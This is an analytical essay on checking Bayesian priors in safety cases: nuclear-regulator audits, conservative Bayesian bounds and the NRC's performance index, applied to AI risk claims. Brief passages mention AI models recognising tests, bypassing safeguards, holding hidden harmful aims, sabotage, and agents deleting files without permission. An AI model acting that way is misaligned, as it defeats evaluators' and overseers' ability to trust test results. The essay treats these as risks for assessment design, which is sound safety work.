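Gentillon and colleagues recalculated the four priors for failure to start and found all of them wrong. For one class of diesel pump, the intended distribution had a mean of 0.00868 and a variance of 0.0036. The draft gave it as Beta(1.39, 159), which has the right mean but a variance of only 0.00005. The correct distribution was Beta(0.0123, 1.40). NRC noted that the analyst had apparently used the formula for the second parameter to calculate the first.

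By the a+b measure, the mistaken prior was equivalent to about 160 starts, and the intended one to only 1.4. The medium-pressure version of this pump had 22 real starts, all successful, so the mistaken prior had about seven times as much weight as the evidence.

The error made the estimate more cautious. The mistaken prior gave a probability of failing to start of 0.0076, while the correct formula with the same variance factor would have given about 0.0005. That lower figure isn't credible either, because the group had multiplied the variance by so much that the correct prior has a 5th percentile below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The wrong formula shrank the variance that the tuning had inflated, so the results looked reasonable, which is probably why the group noticed neither mistake.

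An auditor can recalculate the mean and variance from the stated parameters in a minute, and doing so would have exposed the problem. Auditors also make mistakes. In Gentillon and colleagues' table, the corrected variance factors appear to be one row out of place, which a reader can notice by comparing the table with the values in their text.

### Measuring how much the prior matters

To see how much the results depended on the priors, Gentillon and colleagues replaced them with three alternatives. One was the Jeffreys prior, which is not based on installed equipment. The other two were constrained noninformative priors with means of 4 and 10 times the installed value. A constrained noninformative prior fixes the mean and otherwise adds as little information as possible. For an hourly rate, this means setting a to 0.5 and choosing b to give the required mean.

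The table gives the estimated failures per running hour for three classes. The figures for the constrained priors follow from the definition above.

| Class and record | Owners' group's prior | Constrained, 4 times installed | Constrained, 10 times installed | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-voltage diesel generators, 0 failures in 8.9 hours | 0.0058 | 0.0055 | 0.012 | 0.056 |
| Medium-pressure motor-driven pumps, 1 in 35.4 hours | 0.0010 | 0.0014 | 0.0034 | 0.042 |
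| Motor-driven air compressors, 0 in 19 hours | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00013 | 0.026 |

The Jeffreys prior gave the highest mean in nearly every case that the reviewers compared. For the air compressors, it gave a failure rate almost 500 times the one from the owners' group's prior. Neither estimate is much evidence of how often these compressors fail, because the Jeffreys estimate of one failure in 38 hours mostly reflects how briefly they had been run, and the other comes almost entirely from data on installed compressors.

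The label "weakly informed" was misleading here. The owners' group's prior for the compressors was equivalent to about 21,000 running hours, compared with 19 real ones. Even the constrained prior with the same mean was equivalent to about 9,300 hours, so fixing a very low mean is already a strong assumption. The constrained prior responds more strongly to failures, since a single failure would triple its estimate but not quite double the owners' group's estimate.

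The constrained prior also works better when the multiplier is uncertain. When its mean is 4 times the installed rate, its 95th percentile is about 15 times that rate, which is higher than all but one of the ratios in the validation table. Gentillon and colleagues suggested replacing the tuned priors with constrained ones whose mean is some multiple of the installed value.

### When the data contradict the prior

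An auditor can also check for prior-data conflict, which occurs when the observed results are very surprising under the prior. Gentillon and colleagues warn that when a prior gives little probability to the values the data support, the posterior may still stay close to the prior. A reader who sees only the posterior could miss the disagreement.

To test for conflict, calculate how probable the prior made a result at least as bad as the one observed. For a Beta(1, b) prior, the probability of at least one failure in n tests is n/(n+b). For at least two, multiply this by (n−1)/(n+b−1). Under the developer's Beta(1, 9999) prior from the earlier dispute, 1,000 tests give:

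| Failures in 1,000 tests | Chance of at least this many under the prior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.00018 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 0.00027 |
| 3 | 0.08% | 0.00036 |

Two failures would be a clear warning, because the observed rate would be 1 in 500 and the posterior mean only about a seventh of that. One failure would not be surprising enough to count as a conflict by the usual 5% standard. The posterior mean would also stay below the limit of 1 in 5,000 used in that dispute, so the system would pass with an observed failure rate five times the limit.

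For example, the owners' group's draft gave medium-pressure motor-driven pumps a prior equivalent to 0.84 failures in about 1,720 hours. This implied a 1.7% chance of any failure in 35.4 hours of running, and one occurred. The draft had 11 such priors, so one surprise this large could easily be luck. But the high-pressure version of the pump had failed twice in 255 hours, and Montecalvo put its running failure rate at 80 times that of installed pumps. Together, these results suggest that installed pumps were a poor guide.

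The check should flag only results worse than expected. Under a uniform prior, half of all tests are expected to fail, so 1,000 tests without a failure would formally conflict with it, but nobody would reject a safety case for that reason.

A badly wrong prior can also pass the check. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times the mean of Beta(1, 9999). With 1,000 tests, the check flags the prior if there are at least two failures, and the chance of that is only 26%. With 10,000 tests, the threshold is five failures, and the chance of reaching it is 97%.

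If there is a conflict, the developer may have good reason to abandon the prior, but picking a new one at that point repeats the mistake the owners' group made. The developer can avoid this by writing a rule in advance, like the one in agent B's specimen statement.

### What the owners' group did next

NRC told the group in June 2020 that it was concerned about how heavily the method relied on subjective engineering judgement. It also said the work would provide a robust basis for FLEX failure probabilities if the group addressed the audit's concerns.

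The group removed the tuned priors. *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis* (Degonish, 2022) describes the revised method, which merges the 16 classes into five. Every merged class had enough records that the group did not need to use installed equipment as a starting point. Nine of the ten final estimates use the Jeffreys prior, and the tenth uses a method that lets failure rates vary between plants. The group did not need the constrained prior but kept it for future use.

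The group corrected the double counting and dropped tests from before each plant's FLEX programme. For diesel generators, the number of starts fell from 2,549 to 1,549, while failures to start fell only from 70 to 67, so the observed failure rate rose from 2.7% to 4.3%. Running hours fell from 4,270 to 937, and the failure rate per hour roughly tripled. With this many records, no reasonable prior could have changed the estimates as much as these corrections did.

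Some of the auditors' concerns remained, including that most diesel generator tests still ran without a load. The group replied that it had found at most one failure that looked like a failure to take up load, but tests run mostly without a load would rarely reveal such a failure.

The group also used judgement when it decided to treat all plants as having the same failure rate. It ran a statistical check and planned to let the rate differ between plants if the result fell below 0.15 or above 0.85. The result for diesel pumps failing to start was 0.144, which the group called borderline, and it pooled the plants anyway. Degonish disclosed the decision, so a reader can disagree with it.

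The diesel generator results are harder to explain. One plant had 8 failures in 28 starts and another had none in 104. A standard test for differences between plants gave a p-value of about 3 in 10 trillion. Degonish considered that test unreliable with so few failures per plant and relied on a Bayesian version, whose result of 0.548 gave no sign of a difference. But if every plant shared the overall failure rate of 4.3%, the chance of 8 or more failures in 28 starts would be about 1 in 57,000. That is strong evidence that the plants differ, even allowing for the fact that any of the 51 could have produced such a result. The pooled estimate may be reasonable for the industry as a whole, but its range is too narrow to be a good prior for any one plant.

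The group and NRC met again in December 2021 to discuss the revision. NRC had planned to take a position on the final report, but *Summary of the December 9, 2021, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Closed Meeting* (Fields, 2022) records that this meeting produced no regulatory decisions or commitments.

### Peer review of nuclear risk models

Few priors are checked by a dedicated team of statisticians. For most US nuclear risk models, peer reviewers do much of the checking before the regulator looks at the result. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (Regulatory Guide 1.200, 2020) describes one acceptable way to show that a plant's risk model is good enough to support a regulatory decision.

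Standards bodies publish minimum requirements for risk models, the NRC endorses them with its own exceptions and clarifications, and peer reviewers check whether a particular model meets them. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), a proposed update, explains that this arrangement saves NRC staff from reviewing the whole model in depth, so they can concentrate on key assumptions and the problems that peer reviewers raised. Staff may still look more closely at unusual requests or new methods.

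Peer review works best when reviewers have an agreed standard to check against, and it could easily miss a bad prior that comes from outside the plant. The owners' group wanted plants to use its estimates as priors in their own models. A reviewer at one plant might confirm that someone had copied an estimate correctly but never ask where it came from. Auditing the estimates at their source protects every plant that uses them.

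AI developers have no comparable standard for calculating the risk of a catastrophe, so an outside reviewer such as METR has to judge both the method and how the developer applied it. Under NRC's approach, almost every case would count as a new method. Peer review could take less work once developers settle on common methods. Until then, the Idaho review is the better model, in which a small team with access to the underlying records recalculates the results and publishes its own.

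### What an audit cannot settle

Two competent auditors with the same records should agree on where a prior came from, whether its arithmetic is right, whether the developer chose the prior before seeing the data, whether someone else could rebuild it, and how much it affects the result. They may still disagree about whether the belief it expresses is true.

The multiplier of 4 was an exception because portable equipment fails often enough to test it. No such test is available for an event that has never happened. Suppose a developer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten million per year, a critic puts it at one in a thousand, and ten years pass without one. That outcome had a probability of 99% under the critic's estimate and almost 100% under the developer's. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely to be correct would now favour the developer's by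 50.3% to 49.7%.

An auditor could check how well the developer has predicted lesser failures, such as agents deleting files without permission. If the developer has repeatedly underestimated these, its estimates of catastrophic risk deserve less trust. A good record is weaker evidence for trusting those estimates, because catastrophes may have largely unrelated causes.

The developer's prior of one in ten million and the critic's prior of one in a thousand could therefore both pass every check in a competent audit. An auditor who finds one of them more convincing can say so, but should report that view separately from the audit's findings, as one more expert opinion.

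## What can be claimed when the parties agree on only part of a prior?

When two conflicting priors both pass an audit, the people who hold them may still share some beliefs. For example, they may both be 90% confident that the failure probability is below a certain bound. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only these shared beliefs. The analyst considers every prior consistent with those beliefs, updates each on the test results, and reports the least favourable posterior.

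### How the method began

*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the method to make an informal engineering argument rigorous. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the software in its main protection system would fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act). Regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident in the stronger figure, they could treat the weaker one as true.

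Bishop and colleagues worked out when that step is legitimate. Suppose everyone agrees on a probability of 1−x that the failure probability is below y. The least favourable prior puts the 1−x at y itself and the remaining x at certain failure, which gives an expected failure probability of

x + y − xy

To treat 1 in 1,000 as true because of a belief in 1 in 10,000, an expert would need 99.91% confidence in that belief.

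Failure-free tests greatly reduce the worst-case expected failure probability, because they soon rule out very high values. With 99% confidence in a bound of 0.0005, it is 0.0105 before testing and 0.00057 after 50 successes. However, it can never fall below 0.0005, because the least favourable prior puts all 99% on the bound. To claim a lower value, the parties must agree on something about the failure probabilities below the bound. Bishop and colleagues suggest agreeing on a probability that the system has no relevant faults and so never fails.

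| How the parties divide 90% confidence in a bound of 0.0005 | Worst case after 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| No agreed chance that the system never fails | 0.00054 |
| 10% that it never fails, 80% for other values up to the bound | 0.00044 |
| 50% that it never fails, 40% for other values up to the bound | 0.00019 |
| 90% that it never fails | 0.00004 |

Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to defend a belief that a system is perfect than a belief that its failure probability is tiny. The designers of a simple system that they have formally verified may have got it completely right. Someone who thinks a system is too complex to be correct has much less basis for saying that it fails only once in a million demands.

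### Deriving the simplest case

The last row of the table is the simplest case, in which the parties agree only on t, the probability that the system never fails. Suppose the rest of the prior, 1−t, sits at a single failure probability q. After n successes, the chance of failure on the next demand is

(1−t) q (1−q)^n / [t + (1−t)(1−q)^n]

The denominator is the total probability of n successes. The numerator is the probability that the system is faulty, passes n times and then fails.

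The analyst now looks for the q that makes this chance largest. If q is large, n successes almost rule it out, and if q is tiny, the next demand is unlikely to fail anyway. The worst value is therefore somewhere in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives

t[(n+1)q − 1] = (1−t)(1−q)^(n+1)

At that value of q, the chance of failure simplifies to q − (1−q)/n. A pocket calculator is enough to solve the equation by trial and error.

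| Agreed t | Worst q for n = 1,000 | Highest chance of failure on the next demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| 0.5 | 0.0013 | 0.00028 |
| 0.9 | 0.0010 | 0.00004 |
| 0.99 | 0.0010 | 0.000004 |

With ten times as many clean tests, each bound falls to about a tenth.

Spreading the remaining probability, 1−t, over several values of q can't produce a worse result than putting it all on the worst single value. The numerator and denominator both become averages over those values, and the ratio of the averages can't exceed the largest of the individual ratios. The bound therefore holds for every prior that gives the system a probability t of never failing.

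Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, used the same kind of prior to predict longer periods without failure. If t is 0.5 and a fleet of cars has run for a year without a certain kind of failure, the chance of another such year is at least 83%. This lower bound falls towards t as the predicted period gets longer.

They also warn against filling the gap with a uniform prior. If t is 0.5 and the other half of the prior is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a faulty system is expected to fail half the time. This assumption is less cautious than it looks, because such a system would almost certainly fail early in testing, so 1,000 successes nearly rule it out. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about one in a million, roughly 280 times lower than in the worst case.

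### What the auditor checks now

The auditor now has to judge only t instead of the whole prior curve. A higher t always gives a lower bound, so the parties don't need to agree on the exact value of t. If the developer says 0.9 and the reviewer says 0.5, both accept "at least 0.5". The bound after 1,000 clean tests is then 0.00028, which is too high to meet the limit of 1 in 5,000 from their earlier dispute.

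A conservative bound can still be low. With t at 0.9, the bound is less than half the 0.00009 that the developer obtained from Beta(1, 9999). A 90% belief that a system will never fail is extremely strong, and no beta prior can express it, because beta priors give zero probability to a failure probability of exactly zero.

The auditor's usual checks on the timing of the prior and the quality of the tests still apply. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent.

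### The figures for self-driving cars

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to self-driving cars, where some failures will occur. In the United States in 2013, the rate for human drivers was 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. In the paper's example, a company aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers and has some prior confidence that it has succeeded. It wants to be 95% confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

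| Method | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| Classical statistics, no prior | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence in the goal | 69 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence in the goal | 476 million |

The least favourable prior puts the agreed confidence exactly at the company's goal and the rest just above the human rate. The required miles can then be calculated with the odds form of Bayes' rule. If the agreed confidence is 90%, the prior odds are 9 to 1, and the miles driven must raise them to 19 to 1, or 95% confidence. The conservative method requires fewer miles than the classical one once prior confidence exceeds about 50%.

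A fatality makes the claim much harder to support. After one fatality, the company would need 3.9 billion miles to show a rate below 4.12 per billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence, while the Jeffreys prior would require 0.95 billion. The difference comes from the floor the parties agreed on. They accepted that no car can have a rate below one fatality in 10^15 miles, because tyres and engines also fail. The least favourable prior places the 90% at this floor, where even one fatality would be extremely unlikely. If the parties had agreed on a floor of one in 10^12 miles, the requirement would fall to about 2.2 billion. An auditor should therefore check the floor as carefully as the 90%.

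Zhao and colleagues also considered what happens when the company updates its software. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If everyone is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs 19 million, and if they are 80% confident, it needs 170 million. The 170 million is higher than the old version's own requirement because the 90% confidence in the goal applied only to the old version.

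A very long clean record for the old version can count against the new one. The least favourable prior assigns the 1% doubt to a case where the old version is nearly perfect and the new one is as bad as the limit. Each clean mile by the old version makes this case more plausible. After about 14 billion clean miles, the new version would again need test miles of its own. An AI developer who relies on a predecessor's record faces the same problem.

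### When the tests may not be independent

If a reviewer has even a small doubt that tests are independent, additional clean tests can eventually reduce worst-case confidence in a claim. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, modelled a reviewer who wants to know whether a failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. The reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that successes tend to follow successes, and a 5% chance of the opposite pattern. As clean tests accumulate, worst-case confidence that the failure probability is below the bound rises at first, then falls towards zero.

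The fall happens because the least favourable explanation for a long run of successes is that the first result determines all the others. A system with a failure probability just above the limit would then pass any number of tests with a probability of 0.9999. If the tests were independent, a system with any failure probability above zero would eventually fail. A long enough clean run is therefore evidence for the least favourable explanation. In practice, results might be linked in this way because all the tests are easy or because the program that marks them misses failures. An AI model that recognises tests would have much the same effect.

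Salako and Zhao (2022) showed in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that worst-case confidence does not collapse if the parties agree on a probability, t, that the system never fails. Instead, it rises to a ceiling of about t/(t+d), where d is the probability that successes cluster. With t at 0.9 and d at 5%, the ceiling is 94.7%, so the system could never meet a 95% standard through failure-free tests alone.

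A few failures can help. They show that the first success did not determine every later result, so the tests can reveal at least some failures. In the self-driving car example, confidence could then approach 100%, though only after far more miles. For this, the parties must agree on a belief in a low but non-zero failure rate, because a single failure rules out a failure rate of zero.

### A prior can be conservative for one claim and optimistic for another

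The least favourable prior depends on what the developer wants to claim and on the test results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) therefore calls the conservatism of using such a prior "relative, not absolute". The paper gives a general solution for the chance of passing a stated number of future tests when the parties have agreed how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of several ranges.

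In the simplest case, with t at 0.5 and 1,000 clean tests, the worst q for the next demand is 0.0013. Under that prior, the probability that the system never fails rises from 50% to 78%. The conservative figure for this probability is still 50%, because the worst q for this claim is close to zero, and 1,000 tests would almost never detect such a rare fault. A developer who reported 78% as conservative would be using the worst-case prior for a different claim.

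Zhao and colleagues used the worst prior for an expected fatality rate to calculate confidence in a limit, and vice versa. Both results were too optimistic, so a safety case that reports several conservative figures needs a separate calculation for each.

### Reporting the whole range

Conservative Bayesian inference is closely related to robust Bayesian analysis, which Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. In a robust analysis, the analyst replaces a single prior with a family of priors and reports the lowest and highest posterior values. A narrow range means the choice of prior within the family matters little. Conservative Bayesian inference reports only the unfavourable end of that range.

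One common family starts from a stated prior and allows for the chance that it is wrong. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied the posterior probabilities that result when a fraction ε of the prior can take other forms. The developer's Beta(1, 9999) prior gives these ranges after 1,000 clean tests if that fraction can take any form at all:

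| Share of the prior that can take any form | Lowest mean | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |
| 10% | 0.00008 | 0.00013 |
| 50% | 0.00004 | 0.00037 |

With 10% doubt about the developer's prior, the system meets the limit of 1 in 5,000 across the whole range. Whether it meets the limit with 50% doubt depends on what replaces the doubted half of the prior. The half-and-half mixture with a uniform prior gave 0.00009, which is within the limit, but that is only one member of this family, and a favourable one for the developer.

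### Is the bound too pessimistic to use?

The bound can require many more tests than a fully specified prior. Salako and Muhammad compared the two for a claim that software has a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands. With a uniform prior, the claim required 4,602 tests without a failure. When they kept only the probabilities the uniform prior gives to failure rates below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000, the claim required 46,861.

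Salako and Muhammad reply that the method can only be as conservative as the agreed beliefs and the observations allow. The uniform prior gives a 99.99% probability to failure rates above 1 in 10,000. The three facts don't specify how that probability is spread, so the least favourable prior puts it where it most weakens the claim. If the parties can justify adding more detail, the bound moves towards the ordinary Bayesian answer. The tenfold increase in testing shows how much the original conclusion depended on details nobody had defended.

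Doubts about the statistical model are harder to deal with. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, argue that robustness and learning are to some degree opposed. Tightly constraining how probable the data are makes the answer robust but prevents learning, and relaxing the constraint does the reverse. The simplest case avoids the worst of this problem because everyone accepts the formula for the probability of n successes. The guarantee weakens quickly once someone doubts that formula, as the results for correlated tests show.

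A related complaint is that nobody believes the worst-case prior. No engineer thinks that a system either never fails or fails exactly 1.3 times in 1,000. Salako and Muhammad accept this and say that the agreed statements represent the assessor's beliefs, while the worst-case prior only shows what those statements don't rule out.

The parties can also exclude implausible shapes. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, allowed only distributions with a single peak. In the simplest case, the parties agree that, if the system can fail, higher failure probabilities are never more plausible than lower ones. With t = 0.5, this lowers the bound after 1,000 clean tests from 0.00028 to 0.00021, so most of the pessimism remains even without the implausible spike.

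*Posterior Belief Assessment* (2015) raises a different objection to robust analysis. Unless the answer is practically the same for every prior in the family, it is unclear what the analyst is entitled to believe. This objection matters if the analyst wants a best estimate, but for a decision to deploy, it may be enough to know that even the worst figure is acceptable. If the worst figure is unacceptable, the parties' shared beliefs don't support deployment, though the system may still be safe.

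The value of t is still subjective, and changing it from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the bound by a factor of seven. The method reduces the subjective part to one number that people can argue about openly, but it provides no evidence for that number. The result also depends on which statements the parties agree on. When Salako and Muhammad moved one boundary in their example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000, the number of required tests fell from 46,861 to 39,294, although both versions were consistent with the same uniform prior.

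### What could support a value of t for an AI model?

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of evidence that conventional software is free of faults. The same organisation may have used the same process to build similar products that proved free of faults, or its checks may be known to catch a high percentage of faults. Neither source is conclusive, because a product that has never failed might still have a rare fault. They therefore also allow a weaker claim, that the failure probability is either zero or very close to it.

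For a general-purpose AI model, t should be close to zero if "failure" means any harmful answer, since it's hard to believe that no request could produce one. The claim has to cover a narrower kind of failure for t to be large enough to be useful.

One candidate is a simple safeguard around the model, such as a program that blocks every payment without a human's approval. Engineers may be able to verify it by conventional methods even though they can't verify the model. Zhao and colleagues make this argument for self-driving cars with separate safety systems that don't rely on machine learning. The value of t would then apply only to the harm that the safeguard prevents, and only if the model can't bypass it.

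Inability is another candidate, because a model that cannot provide meaningful help with a certain kind of attack will never do so, however often people ask. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a framework for building and assessing safety cases, links confidence that a system has no faults to conservative Bayesian inference. Barrett and colleagues used this framework to argue that a model could not help with cyberattacks. If t were about 70%, as in their example with 95% confidence in each component, 1,000 clean tests would give a bound of about 1 in 7,000. The bound would apply only while the model and its tools stayed the same, because better tools might give the model the missing ability.

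The absence of hidden harmful aims could also serve as t for deliberate sabotage. Anthropic's statement that its models are "relatively unlikely" to have such aims expresses this belief in words. A developer might try to put a number on it using the record of earlier models. With a uniform prior for the share of models without such aims, eight harmless predecessors would give the next one a 90% chance of being harmless. But this calculation uses another prior, treats all nine models as comparable and assumes that someone would have noticed if one of the eight were harmful.

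Experience in other industries is a reason to keep t modest. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of safety assessments that went badly wrong despite thorough and costly checks. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, describes dependability claims as "so often wrong". If one in five comparable assessments had missed a serious fault, a developer would need a special reason to set t above 0.8, however persuasive its own argument seemed.

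Measuring that error rate is difficult even for ordinary software. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) point out that good safety-critical software should show no faults in late checks and no failures in use, so nobody can evaluate the standards behind it by counting faults or failures. They propose testing by experiment whether confidence in fault-freeness leads to sound predictions. AI developers could do something similar by planting known dangerous behaviours in test models and recording how often their assessors wrongly clear them. This would give direct evidence about the assessment, though planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

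## Does a standard prior set by a regulator make estimates comparable?

When the parties can't agree on a prior, a regulator can choose one for them. The NRC designed such a system for US nuclear plants in the early 2000s. It made the plants' failure probabilities directly comparable, since two plants with the same failure record for the same kind of pump would calculate the same probability. Their estimates of risk could still differ several-fold, because each plant put that probability into its own model of how accidents happen.

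### The index and its prior

The NRC's Mitigating Systems Performance Index covers six safety systems at each reactor, including emergency power and the auxiliary feedwater that removes heat when the normal supply fails. Every quarter, the plant's operator calculates how much the last three years of equipment failures and maintenance downtime have changed the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million per year is rated GREEN. An increase between that and one in 100,000 is WHITE, which brings more inspection, and a larger one is YELLOW. The NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results*, published in 2005, explains the design and reports on a pilot at 20 reactors.

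Each kind of equipment failure contributes

importance × (current failure probability − industry average)

The importance is how much the core damage frequency rises per unit of failure probability, and it comes from the plant's own risk model. The operator calculates the current failure probability by updating the standard prior with the last 12 quarters of results. The prior is a constrained noninformative prior, the kind that the Idaho review later suggested for FLEX equipment, and its mean is the industry average for that type of component. Each quarter, the operator starts again from the same prior and uses the latest 12 quarters of results, so no plant can build up a stronger prior of its own.

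For turbine-driven pumps in auxiliary feedwater systems, the industry average was 0.009 failures per start, which gives a prior of Beta(0.485, 53.3). The prior is therefore worth about 54 starts. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant records one failure in 52 starts. The posterior mean is

(0.485 + 1) / (0.485 + 53.3 + 52) ≈ 0.014

The Jeffreys prior would give 1.5/53, or 0.028.

| Failures in 52 starts | Observed rate | Constrained prior, mean 0.009 | Jeffreys prior |
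|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.066 |

The choice of prior affects the index more than these figures suggest, because only the difference from the industry average counts. One failure adds 0.005 to the estimate with the constrained prior and 0.019 with the Jeffreys prior, almost four times as much. With the Jeffreys prior, even a pump with no failures has an estimate of 0.0094, which is slightly above the industry average and would count against the plant.

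### Why the NRC chose this prior

The index has to detect worsening performance from very little data. A pump that fails at the average rate has a 38% chance of at least one failure in 52 starts, and an 8% chance of two or more. An index that reacts strongly to each failure will therefore produce many false alarms.

In Appendix J of its report, the NRC compares three ways of estimating current performance. Using the observed failure rate with no prior gave too many false alarms. A prior based on how much long-term averages vary between plants gave so little probability to large changes that a real decline could go unnoticed. The constrained prior gave the best balance between false alarms and missed declines. It was also easy to use, because it requires only one input, the industry average.

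The NRC chose its prior by asking how often the resulting decisions would be wrong. This suits a regulator well because two parties can both check an error rate even if they have different beliefs about a particular pump.

The researchers knew that the constrained prior would still give false indications in many cases. They thought a mixture prior, with one part for normal equipment and another for degraded equipment, was promising. With it, the estimate would barely change after one failure but would change quickly after several. But the NRC would have needed agreement on what "degraded" meant and how common it was, so it kept the simpler prior and corrected the warnings afterwards.

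### The frontstop and the backstop

A single failure above normal could turn the indicator WHITE in 17% to 24% of the systems in the pilot, depending on how the NRC treated failures with a shared cause. In the pump example, one failure would do so at any plant where the pump's importance exceeded about 2 in 10,000 per year. One electrically driven auxiliary feedwater pump at the Braidwood 1 reactor had an importance of 5 in 10,000.

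The NRC's remedy was the "frontstop", which caps the contribution of the most significant single failure at half the GREEN limit. In the NRC's example, a pump failure contributes 4 in a million per year and downtime adds 0.3 in a million. The total of 4.3 would be WHITE, but the cap reduces it to 0.8, which keeps the system GREEN. A second failure of the same size would make the system WHITE, and the cap would then no longer apply, so it can't prevent a system that belongs in YELLOW from being rated YELLOW.

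Other indicators hardly responded to failures. In about 11% of the systems, every component would have needed more than 20 failures in three years to reach WHITE, because the plant's model gave those components so little importance. The NRC wanted a warning anyway, since a run of failures might point to a problem that also affected other equipment. It added a "backstop", a limit on the number of failures regardless of their calculated effect. The limit is roughly

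4.65 × expected failures + 4.2

With 52 starts at the average failure rate, the expected number of failures is 0.47 and the limit is six. The NRC set these limits so that the probability of a false alarm would be at most 1% and at most 5% of alarms would be false.

At the San Onofre 2 reactor, the pumps that supply seawater for cooling failed six times in 2001 and 2002. The cooling system still scored slightly better than its baseline on the index, partly because the equipment had spent less time than usual out of service. The backstop for those pumps was seven failures, so one more would have triggered a warning.

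The prior itself can also make an indicator insensitive to failures. When a constrained prior has a very low mean, one failure only triples the estimate, as with the FLEX air compressors. A regulator that set a standard prior for rare AI failures would therefore need something like the backstop. Without it, a developer could report a reassuring estimate after a result that ought to stop the release.

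### What still differed between plants

The pilot covered 100 indicators, five for each of 20 reactors. The NRC calculated each one twice, once with the plant's risk model and once with its own. Both calculations used the same failure records, priors and industry averages, so any difference came from the risk models. The table shows some of the results for the last quarter of 2002, before the frontstop was applied. The values are changes in core damage frequency per million years.

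| Reactor and system | Plant's model | NRC's model |
|---|---|---|
| Braidwood 1, auxiliary feedwater | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Salem 1, emergency power | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Palo Verde 2, auxiliary feedwater | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Surry 1, cooling water | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| South Texas 2, auxiliary feedwater | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Millstone 2, residual heat removal | 0.0004 | 0.44 |

An indicator at Palo Verde 2 would have been WHITE with the plant's own model and GREEN with the NRC's, after one pump failure that both calculations treated identically. At South Texas 2, performance was better than average under one model and worse under the other. These differences are among the larger ones; for values above 0.1, the two sets of results generally agreed within a factor of three, and the Palo Verde 2 indicator was the only one of the 100 whose colour differed. But 97 of the indicators were GREEN with the plants' own models,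 so there was little room for the colours to differ.

The NRC had also adjusted its models beforehand to bring them closer to the plants' own models, sometimes using values that its guidelines would not allow. Before those adjustments, its model of Braidwood gave a core damage frequency three times the plant's figure. It also rated auxiliary feedwater one colour higher at both reactors there, YELLOW instead of WHITE at one and WHITE instead of GREEN at the other.

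Much of the Braidwood difference came from a single assumption about cooling the reactor if auxiliary feedwater fails. Operators can then inject water and release it through relief valves. The plant's model assumed that opening one of the two valves was enough, while the NRC's guidelines required both. Changing only this assumption in the NRC's adjusted model raised the importance of the plant's diesel-driven feedwater pump from about 1.1 to 6.2 times the plant's own figure. This effect was larger than that of switching priors in the pump example.

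A task group drew the same conclusion in the NRC's *Letter Report* on the quality of plants' risk models. Two similar plants with acceptable models could get different index values for equivalent systems, and so need different numbers of failures to change colour. For example, the plants' estimates of the chance that operators would fail to lower the reactor's pressure in an emergency varied almost a hundredfold. The group worried most about inappropriate modelling that would lower a system's importance, because the system could then fail more often before anyone received a warning. It recommended checking the assumptions that affected importance most and having NRC staff look closely at plants with unusual results.

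Records of failures differed too. The pilot plants and an industry database each recorded seven failures of diesel generators to start, but partly at different plants. Palo Verde 1 reported one failure in 72 starts, while the database had none in 149. The NRC also found that one plant had apparently entered a single failure in every quarter, counting it 12 times. Even with the frontstop, omitting one failure would shift the index by more than the whole GREEN limit for about 8% of the combinations of component and failure type that the NRC tested.

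### Generic priors for failures with a shared cause

Redundant equipment can fail together, for example when the same faulty part disables two pumps. Few such events occur at any one plant, so the Idaho National Laboratory, which maintains a database of them with the NRC, pools events from across the industry to produce generic priors. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Schroeder and Smith, 2018) lists the versions published since 1998. The table gives the prior mean for the share of failure events in which every component in a group fails.

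| Version | Data from | Both of two fail | All eight fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1980–1995 | 4.7% | 0.91% |
| 2003 | 1985–2003 | 3.1% | 0.014% |
| 2005 | 1991–2005 | 4.1% | 0.015% |
| 2007 | 1991–2007 | 2.6% | 0.013% |

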